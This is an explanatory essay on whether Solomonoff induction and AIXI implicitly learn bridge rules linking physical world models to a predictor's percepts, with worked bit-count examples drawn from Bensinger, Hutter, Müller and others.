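# Whether Solomonoff induction implicitly learns bridge rules from physics to percepts

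## Solomonoff induction and the gap between physics and percepts

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is a mathematical method for predicting how a stream of data will continue. It takes every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and predicts what the weighted programs print next. Nobody can run it exactly, because it uses infinitely many programs and no procedure can tell in general what a program will eventually print. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, nevertheless treat it as a gold standard for practical methods.

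Since 2013 there has been a dispute over what this ideal predictor would learn about its own place in the world. Suppose a predictor's only data come from a video camera bolted to a laboratory wall. Electronics turn each frame into bits, which travel down a cable to a register. Each item of data that arrives is a percept, and the physical route from lens to register is the input channel. Suppose also that the laboratory, like everything else, obeys simple physical laws. The equations have terms for particles and fields but none for the camera, and they don't specify which cable's voltages the predictor will receive. The question is whether a good predictor of these bits must work out both the physics and where in the physical world the bits come from. Some hold that Solomonoff induction does this without any special provision. Critics doubt that it does, or that what it learns would survive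 a change to the camera.

### The universal machine and the mixture

The definition starts from a universal machine U, a fixed computer that can run any program. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, uses machines that read a stream of input bits and write a stream of output bits. Once such a machine has written a bit it never takes it back. A program is a finite string of input bits, and its length is the number of bits in it. A program produces the string x if its output begins with x, whatever it prints afterwards. Since anyone can pad a program with junk at the end, only minimal programs count: those that would no longer produce x if they lost their last bits. The mixture is then

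M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

Rathmanner and Hutter interpret this sum as the probability that U, given coin flips as input, prints something that begins with x. The chance of flipping a particular 10-bit program is 2^(−10), and each extra bit halves a program's contribution to M(x), so the shortest program contributes the most. Its length is the description complexity of x, written K(x), and M(x) is roughly 2^(−K(x)).

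Solomonoff induction predicts by conditioning M on the data x. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), which is the weight of the programs that printed x and go on to print 1, as a share of the weight of all programs that printed x. The shares for 0 and 1 can add up to less than one, because some programs print x and then run forever without printing anything more. M is therefore a semimeasure, not a probability measure. Sterkenburg regards the missing share mainly as a technical drawback that must be accepted to have a universal mixture at all, and is wary of reading it as the probability that the data will stop.

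A toy machine with only four working programs shows the arithmetic. On every other input it prints nothing.

| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 8/32 | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 … |
| B | 3 bits | 4/32 | 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 … |
| C | 4 bits | 2/32 | 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 … |
| D | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 1 0 1 1 1 1 1 … |

Suppose the camera delivers the sequence that C prints. All four programs begin with 0, so the first 0 gets probability 15/32, and the other 17/32 belongs to inputs that print nothing. The second bit, 1, gets probability 1. The third bit, 0, gets probability 11/15 and eliminates B. For the fourth bit, A and D print 1 while C prints 0, so the true bit gets only 2/11. Only C is left after that, so every later bit gets probability 1.

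### What the error bound guarantees

Log loss measures how badly a predictor did. The loss on each bit is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor assigned to the bit that occurred. In the toy case, the four losses are about 1.09, 0, 0.45 and 2.46, which add up to 4 bits, the length of C.

The successive conditional probabilities multiply to M(x), so the total log loss on x is −log₂ M(x). If some program of L bits prints the whole sequence, it contributes at least 2^(−L) to M(x) however long x grows. The total loss therefore never exceeds L, or about L depending on the details of the machine. Each bit that was given a probability below one half adds more than one bit of loss, so this can happen for at most about L bits in the entire infinite stream. Rathmanner and Hutter state a closely related bound, that the probabilities the mixture gives to wrong continuations sum to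 at most L times the natural logarithm of 2. For a 10,000-bit program, that limit is about 6,900 over the entire stream.

A real camera adds noise, and no short program prints noise bit for bit. The general form of the result covers this case. Sterkenburg proves that if a predictor has weight w in a mixture, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that predictor's by at most −log₂ w. This holds for every finite sequence, whatever produced it. A mixture's loss on noise can therefore be large, but not much larger than that of the best short rule for predicting the noise.

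Three features of the guarantee matter for the dispute. The first is that it depends on the choice of universal machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other if it first reads a translator program, so for any sequence, the lengths of its shortest programs on two machines differ by at most the length of the longer translator. But translators can be arbitrarily long. Sterkenburg points out that the difference between a given sequence's complexities on two machines "can be literally anything". A bit count for a law of physics, or for a camera's place in the world, therefore means little unless the machine is specified.

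The bound also doesn't determine the successful program's internal structure. Its proof uses only the fact that M(x) is at least 2^(−L), which holds if any L-bit program prints the right bits. Sterkenburg makes a similar point against the usual appeals to Occam's razor: this property, which he calls dominance, makes the mixture reliable, and it is unclear what the preference for simplicity adds. The bound therefore doesn't show that the program contains a physical world. If the program does contain one, the reason must lie in which short programs print camera data.

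Finally, the bound covers only the sequence that the predictor actually receives. If a technician considers turning the camera towards the window on day 40 but decides against it, the bound does not cover the frames the camera would have sent. Two programs that agree on every frame actually sent have the same loss, even if only one contains a laboratory with a window. If the technician does turn the camera, the bound applies to the new frames, but L is then the length of a program that prints the whole stream, including the change of view. The bound also does not specify when the errors occur, which could be in the first minute or on day 40.

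### From physical laws to percepts

Physical laws do not by themselves determine the bits the predictor receives. A second camera in the laboratory, facing the door, would deliver a different stream from the first, even though both cameras obey the same laws in the same universe with the same history. A complete account of the physics is therefore compatible with either stream, and something further has to determine which one the predictor will get.

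Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, gives an extreme example of this gap. Writing the counting numbers in binary one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on) produces an endless string that contains every finite string, including a digital recording of our entire observable universe. The string is trivial to generate and in a sense describes everything, but a reader cannot use it to predict anything without knowing which part to look at. Finding that part takes as much information as writing out the recording. Ordinary physics is far less extreme but has the same gap. Hutter concludes that a complete theory needs the initial conditions, the law of change, the observer's location, the random noise and the observer's powers of perception. He too uses a video camera as the observer, which avoids the difficulties of modelling a human one.

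Besides location, a physical description leaves out how physical states correspond to percepts. Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013) describes a "type error" between physics and percepts. A physical model describes atoms or quantum fields, while a percept comes in the reasoner's own format, such as a patch of red or a 1 in a register. Suppose an artificial reasoner puts its own hardware under a microscope and finds transistors with positive and negative voltages. It would still need to determine whether a positive voltage corresponds to a 1 or a 0. This is a small step, but the description of the transistors does not contain the answer.

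A bridge rule fills the gap with a function f that takes the state of the modelled world at time t, S(t), and returns the percept f(S(t)). Bensinger illustrates it with an imaginary reasoner called Cai, whose data are a sequence of the colours cyan, magenta and yellow. Cai models the world as a grid of nine tiles, each white, black or gray, which change by fixed local laws. Cai occupies the central tile. The laws govern only how tiles change and don't involve cyan, magenta or yellow. To predict its data, Cai needs a rule such as reading the tiles to the south, west, north and east, in that order, and reporting black as cyan, white as yellow and gray as magenta. The rule picks out a place in the world and translates what is there into a percept. For the laboratory camera, f would have to find the register among all the matter in the model and turn its voltages into bits.

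A reasoner can hold a bridge rule as a hypothesis or as an axiom. A bridge hypothesis has a probability that evidence can raise or lower. If Cai gives 70% to "gray is magenta" and 30% to some rival, the colours Cai sees later can change those probabilities. Designers build a bridge axiom into the machine, and no evidence can change it. Bensinger argues against axioms because designers are not certain how a machine's percepts arise from physics, and making the machine certain does not make up for what they don't know. An axiom is riskier still if the hardware is likely to change.

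Solomonoff induction fits neither description neatly. Its definition has no separate place for f. Its one fixed link, the comparison between the bits a program prints and the bits that arrive, looks like an axiom. But a program may do any computation before it prints, including simulating a laboratory and reading off the state of one register. Such a program would contain its own bridge rule, and the mixture would raise or lower its weight as the data came in, just as for a bridge hypothesis. The two sides disagree about whether the shortest successful programs really divide into a world and a bridge rule.

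### AIXI and the origin of the dispute

Much of the argument concerns an agent, AIXI, rather than a bare predictor. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's design for an ideal agent that combines a Solomonoff-style mixture with the pursuit of reward. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take the actions as input and output percepts, and shorter programs again get more weight. At each cycle AIXI discards the programs that failed to reproduce the past percepts, calculates the expected total reward of each possible course of action up to some horizon, and performs the first action of the best one.

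*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the agent and environment in this set-up as cleanly separated, with fixed channels for actions and observations between them. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist, in the sense that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. More generally, a Cartesian reasoner's hypotheses place the reasoner outside the world, connected to it only through inputs and outputs. A robot running something like AIXI would lack this separation, since a falling shelf could crush the computer that picks its actions.

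The dispute began on Facebook in 2013, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posted his thoughts and answered questions for several hours. Rob Bensinger then worked the material into a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, five of them by March 2014. The posts called the problem naturalized induction. In *Naturalized Induction*, his summary of the collected series, Bensinger (2020) described the task as designing a reasoner that treats itself, its data and its hypotheses as parts of the physical world it reasons about. Solomonoff induction was the standard example of a method that fails to do this. In the comments on *Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger 2014), Yudkowsky put the fault in Solomonoff induction itself, not just in what AIXI adds to it.

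During the Facebook discussion, Kaj Sotala pointed to work by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring on a version of AIXI that sits inside its environment, and Luke Muehlhauser asked Yudkowsky why that work did not already solve the problem. Yudkowsky replied that Orseau and Ring still gave the agent its own tape in their formalism and did not mention bridging laws. Others objected that the separate tape only made the presentation simpler. The exchange shows that Yudkowsky wanted an account of how a model of the world connects to the agent's data, and did not think it enough that the environment could alter the agent.

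Several readers answered that the inductor needs no such help. One, commenting on the first post, considered a world whose state S(t) is computable. This reader argued that because S(t) is useful for predicting the input bits, AIXI will find a function f that locates the machine running it and returns that machine's inputs, and will then predict f(S(t)). On this view, the bridge is "naturally emergent from the formalism". A second reader argued that Cai's hypotheses could be written as Python programs with or without a bridging step and give identical predictions in every circumstance, so the bridge is a convenience of human thinking and not a logical requirement. If the step is optional, successful prediction alone doesn't show that the inductor has learned it, and the first reader must also argue that programs with the step are shorter.

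In a comment on *Bridge Collapse*, V_V gave the broadest version of the reply. V_V argued that an agent trying to explain its observations will come to model itself wherever that helps, provided it is smart enough and can learn without destroying itself first. V_V added that people start out as intuitive dualists and revise that view when they see what drugs and injuries do to the mind. Bensinger allowed that some crude fix might make the flaws harmless in practice, but he doubted that one could be found for every case. He wrote that an agent needs to foresee its own destruction and also to know anything else useful about the physical conditions its computations depend on.

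## The argument that the shortest program contains a world and a bridge rule

The idea that Solomonoff induction finds a bridge rule by itself goes back to the comment under *Building Phenomenological Bridges* where a reader predicted that AIXI would find S(t) and f. Most of the comment was about how such an agent would behave if it expected damage to its machine. Yudkowsky replied that he affirmed everything in it except the last sentence, which compared AIXI's behaviour to that of humans. So he seems to have accepted that the inductor would find something like f, but he disagreed about what an agent would do with it.

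The reader did not derive the result. A derivation takes four steps:

1. The world has a computable state. Some program of K(S) bits takes a time t and returns S(t).
2. The percept at time t is f(S(t)), where f is a computable bridge rule. Once the program for S is available, f takes a further K(f given S) bits.
3. A program can therefore compute S, apply f and print the results. Its length is about K(S) + K(f given S).
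4. With enough data, no much shorter program predicts the percepts as well.

If all four hold, most of the mixture's weight ends up on programs that compute a world and read the percepts off it.

S has to include the initial state of the world as well as its laws, so K(S) is small only if both are simple. Solomonoff induction penalises a program only for its length, not its running time, so a program may start from the early universe and simulate billions of years before it reaches the first camera frame.

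The words "given S" mean that f can use whatever the program for S has already defined. If S stores the electric field at every point, f only has to specify some points, not define an electric field. It must also match the first percept to a moment in the simulation. People disagree about how long f must be, but the argument so far only requires its length to be finite.

Suppose that S takes 40,000 bits, f takes 19,000, and the instructions that join them take 1,000, so the whole program is 60,000 bits long. If it prints the right stream, the error bound limits the total log loss of Solomonoff induction to about 60,000 bits, however long the camera runs. This strong result follows from the first two steps of the argument. The mixture starts with no information about cameras or physics, yet over the whole stream it loses at most about 60,000 bits more than a physicist who knows the laws, the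 initial state and the position of the register.

But 60,000 bits is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest program. The function f discards nearly everything in S(t), and what remains may have a much shorter description. Suppose the camera faces a lamp that switches on and off with every frame, and each percept is a single bit for light or dark, so the stream is 0 1 0 1 and so on. Its cause is a laboratory full of atoms, but a 2-bit program prints it on the toy machine described earlier. The argument therefore depends on the fourth step, that no much shorter program predicts as well.

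### Programs that model the percepts and no world

A percept model is a program that uses patterns in the percepts without computing whatever produces them. For camera data, it might use the facts that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, that each frame resembles the last, and that the picture darkens every evening. It does not represent a laboratory or a sun.

A predictor's avoidable loss is its loss beyond that of a predictor that knows the true probabilities. A 5,000-bit percept model might have an avoidable loss of 0.10 bits per percept, and the 60,000-bit world program might have one of 0.02, perhaps because it rounds some quantities. Both programs give probabilities for the next percept, so an error lowers their weight but doesn't eliminate them. After N percepts, each program's weight is proportional to 2^−(L + aN), where L is its length in bits and a is its avoidable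 loss per percept.

| Percepts seen | Cost of percept model | Cost of world program | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 60,000 | percept model, by 55,000 bits |
| 100,000 | 15,000 | 62,000 | percept model, by 47,000 bits |
| 687,500 | 73,750 | 73,750 | neither |
| 1,000,000 | 105,000 | 80,000 | world program, by 25,000 bits |

The world program starts 55,000 bits behind and gains 0.08 bits per percept, so it catches up after 55,000/0.08 = 687,500 percepts, or about 7 hours and 38 minutes at 25 frames a second. A lead of 10 bits corresponds to odds of 1,024 to 1, and the world program gains 10 bits every 125 percepts. Around that point, therefore, the odds go from 1,024 to 1 against it to 1,024 to 1 in its favour in ten seconds, on average.

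The same arithmetic applies to all shorter programs combined. However many there are, their weights in the mixture add up to at most 1, so their combined head start over the world program is at most 60,000 bits. If each loses at least 0.01 bits per percept more than the world program does, that head start is gone after 6 million percepts, or just under three days of video.

The fourth step is therefore sound whenever every shorter program has a lasting disadvantage in prediction. It fails if one of them predicts as well as the world program, as with the blinking lamp. "Enough data" may also be a very large amount if the world program predicts better only on rare events. Suppose the two programs above did equally well on ordinary frames, and the world program saved 300 bits a year by anticipating an annual event. It would need about 183 years to make up for its extra 55,000 bits of length.

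Comparing only two programs also leaves out the programs between them. For example, a 20,000-bit program could store the shapes of the furniture, the positions of the lamps and a viewpoint near the ceiling, and compute what the room looks like from there. Suppose its avoidable loss is 0.03 bits per percept. Its length plus accumulated loss falls below the percept model's after about 214,000 percepts and stays below the full physical simulation's until 4 million. At 687,500 percepts, where the other two programs tie at 73,750 bits, the room program's total is 40,625.

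The room program models objects and a point from which to view them, so it has a world and a bridge rule of a sort. But its world contains no lens, cable or register. A predictor could learn a world and a bridge rule like these without modeling the hardware that delivers its percepts. This omission hardly matters for predicting the video, but it is very important to the claim that the inductor learns its own place in the physical world.

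Variety in the data favours a more complete physics. Suppose a percept model needs 6,000 bits of special code for each kind of pattern, such as daylight, a pendulum, a boiling kettle or a spider on the lens. With ten kinds it takes 60,000 bits, as many as the world program, and with thirty it takes 180,000. The world program encodes the laws only once, and the patterns follow from them. The saving is smaller if the initial state is complicated, because the world program also needs bits for any accidental detail that the laws don't compress.

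*Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* (2025), a forum post that applies Solomonoff induction to theories of consciousness, defends the world model on similar, empirical grounds, arguing that it is hard to find another credible way to model the world we live in. The post also considers the objection that simulating physics and then finding oneself in it may be the wrong method for a reasoner with limited computing power. This is a good reason to expect practical systems to use something like the room program, but it does not apply to Solomonoff induction itself, which ignores running time.

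### When the physics is random

If the laws are partly random, no program can return S(t) from t alone. The world program instead computes probabilities for whole histories. To predict the next percept, it adds up the probabilities of all histories that f maps to the percepts so far, then calculates the share of that total in which each possible percept comes next.

The general form of the error bound, described earlier, covers this case. *Proof idea*, a forum post on universal induction and statistical learning, states this form for programs that print a probability for the next bit instead of the bit itself. So the third step still holds if "prints the percepts" is replaced with "prints their probabilities".

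Random events do not move the crossover either. Suppose a detector in view of the camera flashes at random in a quarter of the frames. Even a predictor that knows the true probability loses an average of 0.81 bits per frame. A predictor that assigns a flash a probability of one half loses 1 bit per frame, of which 0.19 is avoidable. Over 687,500 frames the unavoidable loss is about 558,000 bits, far more than the total for either program in the table. But this loss is the same for both programs, so it cancels when their totals are compared.

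A deterministic program could also account for the flashes by listing them, which again takes about 0.81 bits per frame in an efficient code. Or the physics could be deterministic because every outcome happens somewhere, as in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Then f has to specify which outcomes this observer sees, so the same bits are in the bridge rule instead. *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* takes this second approach. It treats the Born rule, which gives the probabilities of quantum measurement outcomes, as a probability distribution over who we are, separate from the physics of the Schrödinger equation.

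These accounts make the same predictions with about the same number of bits. They differ in which bits belong to the world and which to the bridge rule, and the percepts can't show which division is correct.

### Three meanings of "learns a bridge rule"

People who say that Solomonoff induction learns a bridge rule may mean any of three things. The predictive claim is that the mixture's predictions come to match those of someone who knows S and f. The structural claim is that the programs with the most weight contain one part that computes a world and another that computes the percepts from that world. The counterfactual claim is that these programs correctly predict what the percepts would be if the observer were changed, for example if someone moved the camera or replaced the cable.

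The error bound supports the predictive claim, provided that S and f are computable. It can't support the structural claim, since, as noted earlier, it doesn't constrain a program's internal structure. A small example shows how much this leaves open. A lamp moves around a ring of four tiles, numbered 0 to 3, and advances by one tile at every tick. A camera above tile 0 reports 1 when the lamp is there and 0 otherwise, so the percepts are 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 and so on. At least three programs print this stream:

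- The lamp program stores the lamp's position, advances it by one at each tick, and prints 1 whenever the position is 0.
- The block program prints 1 0 0 0 over and over.
- The history program begins with a 1, and after that prints 1 exactly when the last three percepts were all 0.

Only the lamp program has a visible division between a world and a rule for reading it. Since all three programs always predict the same percepts, no percept will change their relative weights. If the block program is 20 bits shorter than the lamp program, it starts with about a million times as much weight and keeps that advantage. This generalizes the earlier objection that one can write Cai's hypotheses as Python code with or without a bridging step.

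The shortest program for a real laboratory may be equally hard to divide. It has no room for redundancy, so it may use the same code for the physics and the camera, or omit anything that never affects a pixel. *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* concedes that Solomonoff induction "might squish things together for reasons of compression". The post rejects the argument that the inductor must separate physics from the observer's location because physics is all there is. Still, it suggests that someone who analyzed the code might find the division there "in some sense".

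One way to make that sense precise is to say that a program contains the world if a short decoder could recover S(t) from the program's memory. By this test, the block program contains the lamp, because it has to keep track of its place in the block 1 0 0 0, and that place gives the lamp's position. The history program also passes, because the last three percepts determine where the lamp is. Both results are expected, since a program has to retain whatever about the past makes a difference to future percepts in order to predict well.

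If we add a second lamp that the camera can't see, the full state of the world includes it, but the block program needs no trace of it, and no decoder could recover its position. Good prediction therefore guarantees only that a program tracks the part of the world that affects the percepts, not that it tracks that part separately from the rule that maps it to percepts. This weaker form of the structural claim is probably the most that predictive success alone can support.

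Programs with the same output differ in weight only if they differ in length, and their lengths depend on the universal machine. One could build a universal machine that reads each program as a pair, a world followed by a bridge rule, and runs any other program only after a 1,000-bit prefix. This would give pairs a 1,000-bit advantage. Another machine could give the same advantage to programs of every other form. Both machines satisfy the error bound to within about 1,000 bits. If the shortest program on the first machine had a world part and a bridge part, the reason might be the designer's choice of machine rather than anything in the percepts.

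A similar problem affects a finer division of the bridge rule. *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* splits f into a location and a function that turns any location into an observation. The function would apply everywhere, much like a law of physics, and would tell us what other observers experience. But the post acknowledges that Solomonoff induction could instead use a world and a single function that returns this observer's percepts. The data come from one location, so they never test what the function returns elsewhere. Solomonoff induction will favor a general function only if it makes the program shorter.

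The counterfactual claim is stronger still. The lamp program has an advantage here, because changing a single number in it gives what a camera above tile 2 would have reported, 0 0 1 0. The block program has no number that stands for the camera's position. But even a program with a visible bridge rule can give a wrong answer. In the laboratory, one bridge rule might follow the camera wherever it goes, while another reads the electric field at fixed points in space. Both return the same bits as long as the camera stays bolted to the wall, so the percepts are no evidence for one over the other.

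In the same comment thread, Bensinger objected that AIXI can represent only programs that output strings of digits, and so cannot represent the thought that it is a particular object. This is a serious objection to the counterfactual claim, at least for an agent that has to work out which physical changes would affect its own computation. The predictive claim is unaffected, because a program can print the contents of the right register without labelling the register as "me".

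### Müller's derivation of an apparent world

The four steps begin with a world and end with an inductor that predicts as if it knew the world. In *Law without law*, the physicist Markus Müller (2017) works in the other direction. He assumes no external world, starts from universal induction over the states of an observer, and tries to derive the appearance of a world from it.

Müller is motivated by the idea that a complete description of the world sometimes leaves a question about percepts open. *Algorithmic Idealism*, his web page on the approach, illustrates this with a patient who has paid a company to run a computer simulation of them later. The patient wonders what to expect. The doctor sees nothing to be uncertain about, since the patient already knows everything that will happen: there is a human now, and later there will be a computer running a simulation. But the patient doesn't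 know whether to expect to wake up in the simulation. Müller takes "What will I see next?" as the basic question and asks for a theory that answers it in every case.

In this theory, an observer state is a finite string of bits that records everything in the observer's memory, conscious or not, and the observer's current observations. Müller compares it to a raw dump of the information in a brain. The theory's single postulate is that universal induction determines the chances of what any observer sees next. If the observer is in state x, the chance that y comes next is P(y|x), where P is a version of algorithmic probability, the same kind of quantity as M. States that are easy to describe, given x, are more likely.

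These chances are not the observer's beliefs. Müller gives the example of an insect about to crawl over the edge of a table. It has a high chance of experiencing falling, even if it can't form beliefs or calculate anything. Solomonoff induction is therefore a law of nature in this theory, whereas in the laboratory camera example it was a method used by a reasoner. Müller also uses a countable set of distributions in the role of P, rather than picking one universal machine. These distributions agree with one another in the long run.

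The first main result is that it will seem to observers as if they lived in an external world with simple, computable, probabilistic laws. The reasoning behind results of this kind is close to that behind the error bound. If a program of K(μ) bits computes a probability law μ, then M(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) times μ(x) for every x. So if M gives the real chances, the observer has a chance of at least 2^(−K(μ)) of getting a stream that is typical of μ, in which the chances of what comes next converge to those that μ gives. This guaranteed minimum is 1,024 times smaller for a law of 110 bits than for one of 100 bits. Drawing a stream from M is like drawing a law at random, with short laws favoured, and then following it.

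The convergence requires the law μ to be computable. It happens only in the long run, and there is no guaranteed time by which a particular observer will see lawful behaviour. The chances depend only on the observer's present state, so the past can influence them only through the record in that state. An observer that kept losing its memory would therefore keep losing the evidence that makes the chances converge.

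The second main result concerns other observers. One of Müller's observers, Abby, can describe her experiences as the product of a large computational process and a computable function f_A that extracts her history from it. This function is a bridge rule under another name. A second function, f_B, extracts the history of another observer, Bambi, from the same process, so Abby can calculate probabilities for what Bambi will see next. But by the postulate, the actual probabilities depend on Bambi's own state, and at first they might be unrelated to Abby's calculation.

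Müller proves that the two sets of probabilities nevertheless agree if Bambi has accumulated enough experience. The four steps suggest why. "Run the process and apply f_B" is a program that generates Bambi's experiences, so the error bound limits the total disagreement to about the length of that program. The longer f_B is, the more experience Bambi may need. In extreme situations the two sets of probabilities differ, and Abby may then meet what Müller calls a probabilistic zombie, a being whose behaviour towards her follows different probabilities from those that govern any experience of its own.

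This is strong support for the predictive claim, since Müller derives lawful appearances without assuming that S exists. But it doesn't establish the structural claim. His convergence result is about probabilities for observer states, and many combinations of process and readout function generate the same probabilities. Abby can describe her experiences with a process and an f_A, but the shortest program for them may not have those two parts. His results also don't show that a predictor in an ordinary laboratory would represent its own hardware. Müller describes his starting point as solipsistic, and the external world in his theory is an appearance that holds statistically and in the long run.

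### Whether physics can supply the bridge rule for free

All the calculations so far have counted the bridge rule toward the program's length. One reader of *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* argued that it may add nothing to it, because if the rules for consciousness follow necessarily from the laws of physics, a program shouldn't have to specify them separately. The reader was replying to the post's comparison of two accounts of consciousness by the lengths of their bridge rules. On the computationalist account, experience depends on which computation a brain performs; on the physicalist account, it depends on some particular physical phenomenon, such as the brain's electromagnetic field.

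The principle behind this reply is correct. A program doesn't get longer because its output has many logical consequences. A short program for the digits of pi settles every fact about those digits without extra bits for each fact. If a complete physics entailed which experience goes with which brain state, the bridging laws would likewise already be part of the physics. Defenders of this view also conclude that Solomonoff induction would favour a universe in which the bridging laws are the same for everyone, because an exception for some people would take extra code. Their critics answer that someone who applied Solomonoff induction to their own experience would get a physical world plus the bridging laws for that one person, and that nothing in the data would force them to extend those laws to other people.

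For a predictor with a camera, however, the program has to print the camera's data. The digits of pi all follow from its definition, but a program that prints a hundred of them starting at the millionth still has to specify that starting point, which takes about 20 bits. Similarly, physics may entail the contents of every register in the laboratory, but the program still has to specify which register to print and how to translate its contents into bits, such as whether a positive voltage counts as a 1.

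The definition of K(f given S) already accounts for the point made by defenders of free bridging laws. It counts only the bits that f needs once the program for S is available, so anything that S supplies in a usable form adds no bits. But f still needs bits to find the relevant facts in the simulation, choose among them and put them in the right format. Under the post's division into physics, bridge and location, the reader's argument could at best remove the bits for the bridge, and the location would still require some. If the laboratory has two identical cameras, specifying which one supplies the percepts takes about one bit, and if it has a thousand, about ten.

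## What the bridge rule costs and how it trades against physics

Every bit of a bridge rule halves the weight of the program that contains it. Cai, Bensinger's imaginary reasoner in a grid of nine tiles, is simple enough that we can count most of these bits. The colours so far are CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY, and Cai has to predict the next four.

Bensinger describes two hypotheses that fit these colours. Hypothesis A has complicated laws for how tiles change and uses the bridge rule given earlier, which reads the four neighbouring tiles in a fixed order and translates each shade into a colour. Hypothesis B has much simpler laws and a more complicated bridge rule. The two hypotheses differ in the state they assign to the grid and in the future colours they predict.

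### A single total for laws and bridge

A's bridge rule has to match three colours with three shades (6 ways) and four positions in the group with four directions (24 ways). Specifying one of the 144 combinations takes about 7 bits.

Suppose that a tile's next shade depends on its own shade and those of its four neighbours. Ignoring the edges of the grid, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible situations. A's laws stay the same when the grid is rotated or reflected, which leaves 63 distinct situations. Each has three possible outcomes, so a table of A's laws takes 63 × log₂ 3, or about 100 bits. The starting shades of the nine tiles take another 14 bits. Bensinger gives no bit counts for B, so suppose that its laws take 30 bits and its bridge rule 60.

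| Hypothesis | Laws | Starting tiles | Bridge rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 14 | 7 | 121 |
| B | 30 | 14 | 60 | 104 |

B is 17 bits shorter than A, so it starts with about 131,000 times as much weight. If B's bridge rule took 90 bits instead of 60, A would be 13 bits shorter and start with about 8,000 times as much weight as B. The starting weights depend only on the total lengths. Once the two hypotheses predict different colours, the next group will eliminate at least one of them, regardless of their weights.

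However, sixteen colours are very little evidence. Listing them takes about 25 bits, far fewer than either hypothesis takes. Each further colour adds about 1.6 bits to the list, so B becomes shorter than the list after 66 colours and A after 77, if they keep predicting correctly. Until then, Cai has little reason to be confident in any particular grid.

Bensinger warned against both too much and too little tolerance for complicated bridge rules. Someone who tolerates very complicated ones can defend absurd physics, such as a universe that consists of a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of its atoms to some complex experience. Someone who insists on very simple ones will conclude that the world is made of objects shaped like their own mental states. Solomonoff induction deals with both cases through a single penalty on total length, so a designer doesn't have to set separate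 penalties for complicated physics and complicated bridges.

If the apricot is used to explain the laboratory camera's video, with a separate bridge from each atom to one frame, the bridge rule is a list of frames. Knowing about the apricot doesn't shorten the description of any frame, so the list is as long as the video. If a frame takes 2,000 bits even in an efficient code, the list reaches 60,000 bits, the length of the world program in the earlier example, after 30 frames, or 1.2 seconds. The list also doesn't help predict the next frame.

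A more elaborate apricot theory could put a simulation of the laboratory inside the bridge rule. It would then predict as well as the world program, but the apricot would contribute nothing to the predictions. If the apricot takes 5,000 bits to describe, the theory has 2^−5,000 times the weight of the same program without it. A blank universe that takes 5 bits to describe would reduce the weight by a factor of only 32. The single penalty therefore reduces the weight of theories with useless worlds according to the worlds' length, but it doesn't penalize a program for keeping all its physics in the part labelled the bridge, which leaves the predictions unchanged.

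The world made of mental states has the opposite problem. Its bridge rule adds almost nothing to the description length, but its laws have to generate the percepts directly. It is therefore effectively a percept model, and it succeeds or fails for the reasons given earlier.

Hutter turns this accounting into a rule for choosing between physical theories. A program q writes out the history of the universe as one long string of bits. A second program, s, reads that string and returns the observer's data, so it contains the observer's location, orientation and perceptual abilities. Among all pairs that reproduce the data so far, Hutter selects the one with the smallest Length(q) + Length(s). He calls this pair a complete theory of everything, and calls it subjective because s is specific to one observer. Solomonoff induction instead keeps every program that fits the data, including programs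 that don't divide into a q and an s.

The rule can be used to compare geocentric and heliocentric models. A geocentric model describes the sky more or less as astronomers see it, so its s is short. A heliocentric model needs a longer s to convert positions around the Sun into positions in the Earth's sky. If both fit the old astronomical tables perfectly, the heliocentric model is better only if it saves more bits in q than the conversion adds to s. For example, if it saves 2,000 bits on the planets' motions and the conversion adds 300, its total is 1,700 bits shorter. If a model gets some bits of the tables wrong, its total must also include a list of corrections.

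Hutter also applies the rule to a multiverse that contains every computable universe. A very short program can generate this multiverse by running all programs in turn, but s must then specify the observer's universe, which takes about as many bits as writing down that universe's own program. The total is slightly longer than for an ordinary theory, so moving bits from the physics to the bridge rule gains nothing, as with the apricot.

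### Finding and reading a real register

The bridge rule for a real camera has to locate the register in space and time, track it, and convert its physical state into bits. Picking one of N places takes about log₂ N bits, because each bit can halve the candidates. *Information content of the brain*, which discusses how much information it takes to specify a mind, uses round figures of 10⁸⁰ particles in the universe and 10¹⁸ seconds since it began. Picking one particle in the register therefore takes about 266 bits, and picking the nanosecond of the first frame takes another 90. A program also has to mark where each number ends, which adds a few bits.

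Coordinates are somewhat longer, but they don't change the conclusion. Specifying a point in the observable universe to the nearest micrometre and nanosecond takes about 420 bits. Even at the Planck scale, far below anything physicists can measure, it takes about 820. These numbers grow only logarithmically, so a universe a thousand times wider adds just 10 bits to each of the three spatial coordinates.

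A search rule can be even shorter than one that gives coordinates. It consists of a test and an index that picks out the right place among those that pass. If the test takes k bits and m places pass, the rule takes about k + log₂ m bits. A 100-bit test that leaves 1,000 candidates gives a rule of about 110 bits, which is 156 fewer than picking a particle from the full list.

Hutter uses such a rule to locate a human observer. The program sorts all the stars that have ever existed by date of creation, and the Sun's place in that list takes about 75 bits. The Earth's place among eight planets takes 3 bits, and one person's among 7 billion takes 33. The total is 111 bits, and Hutter calls penalties of this size tiny compared with the differences in predictive power between theories. But his figures cover only the indexes. The program must also recognise a star, a planet and a person in a simulation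 that contains only particles and fields. A star might be easy to define by its mass and temperature, but a person would be much harder to define, and that definition could easily take more bits than the index.

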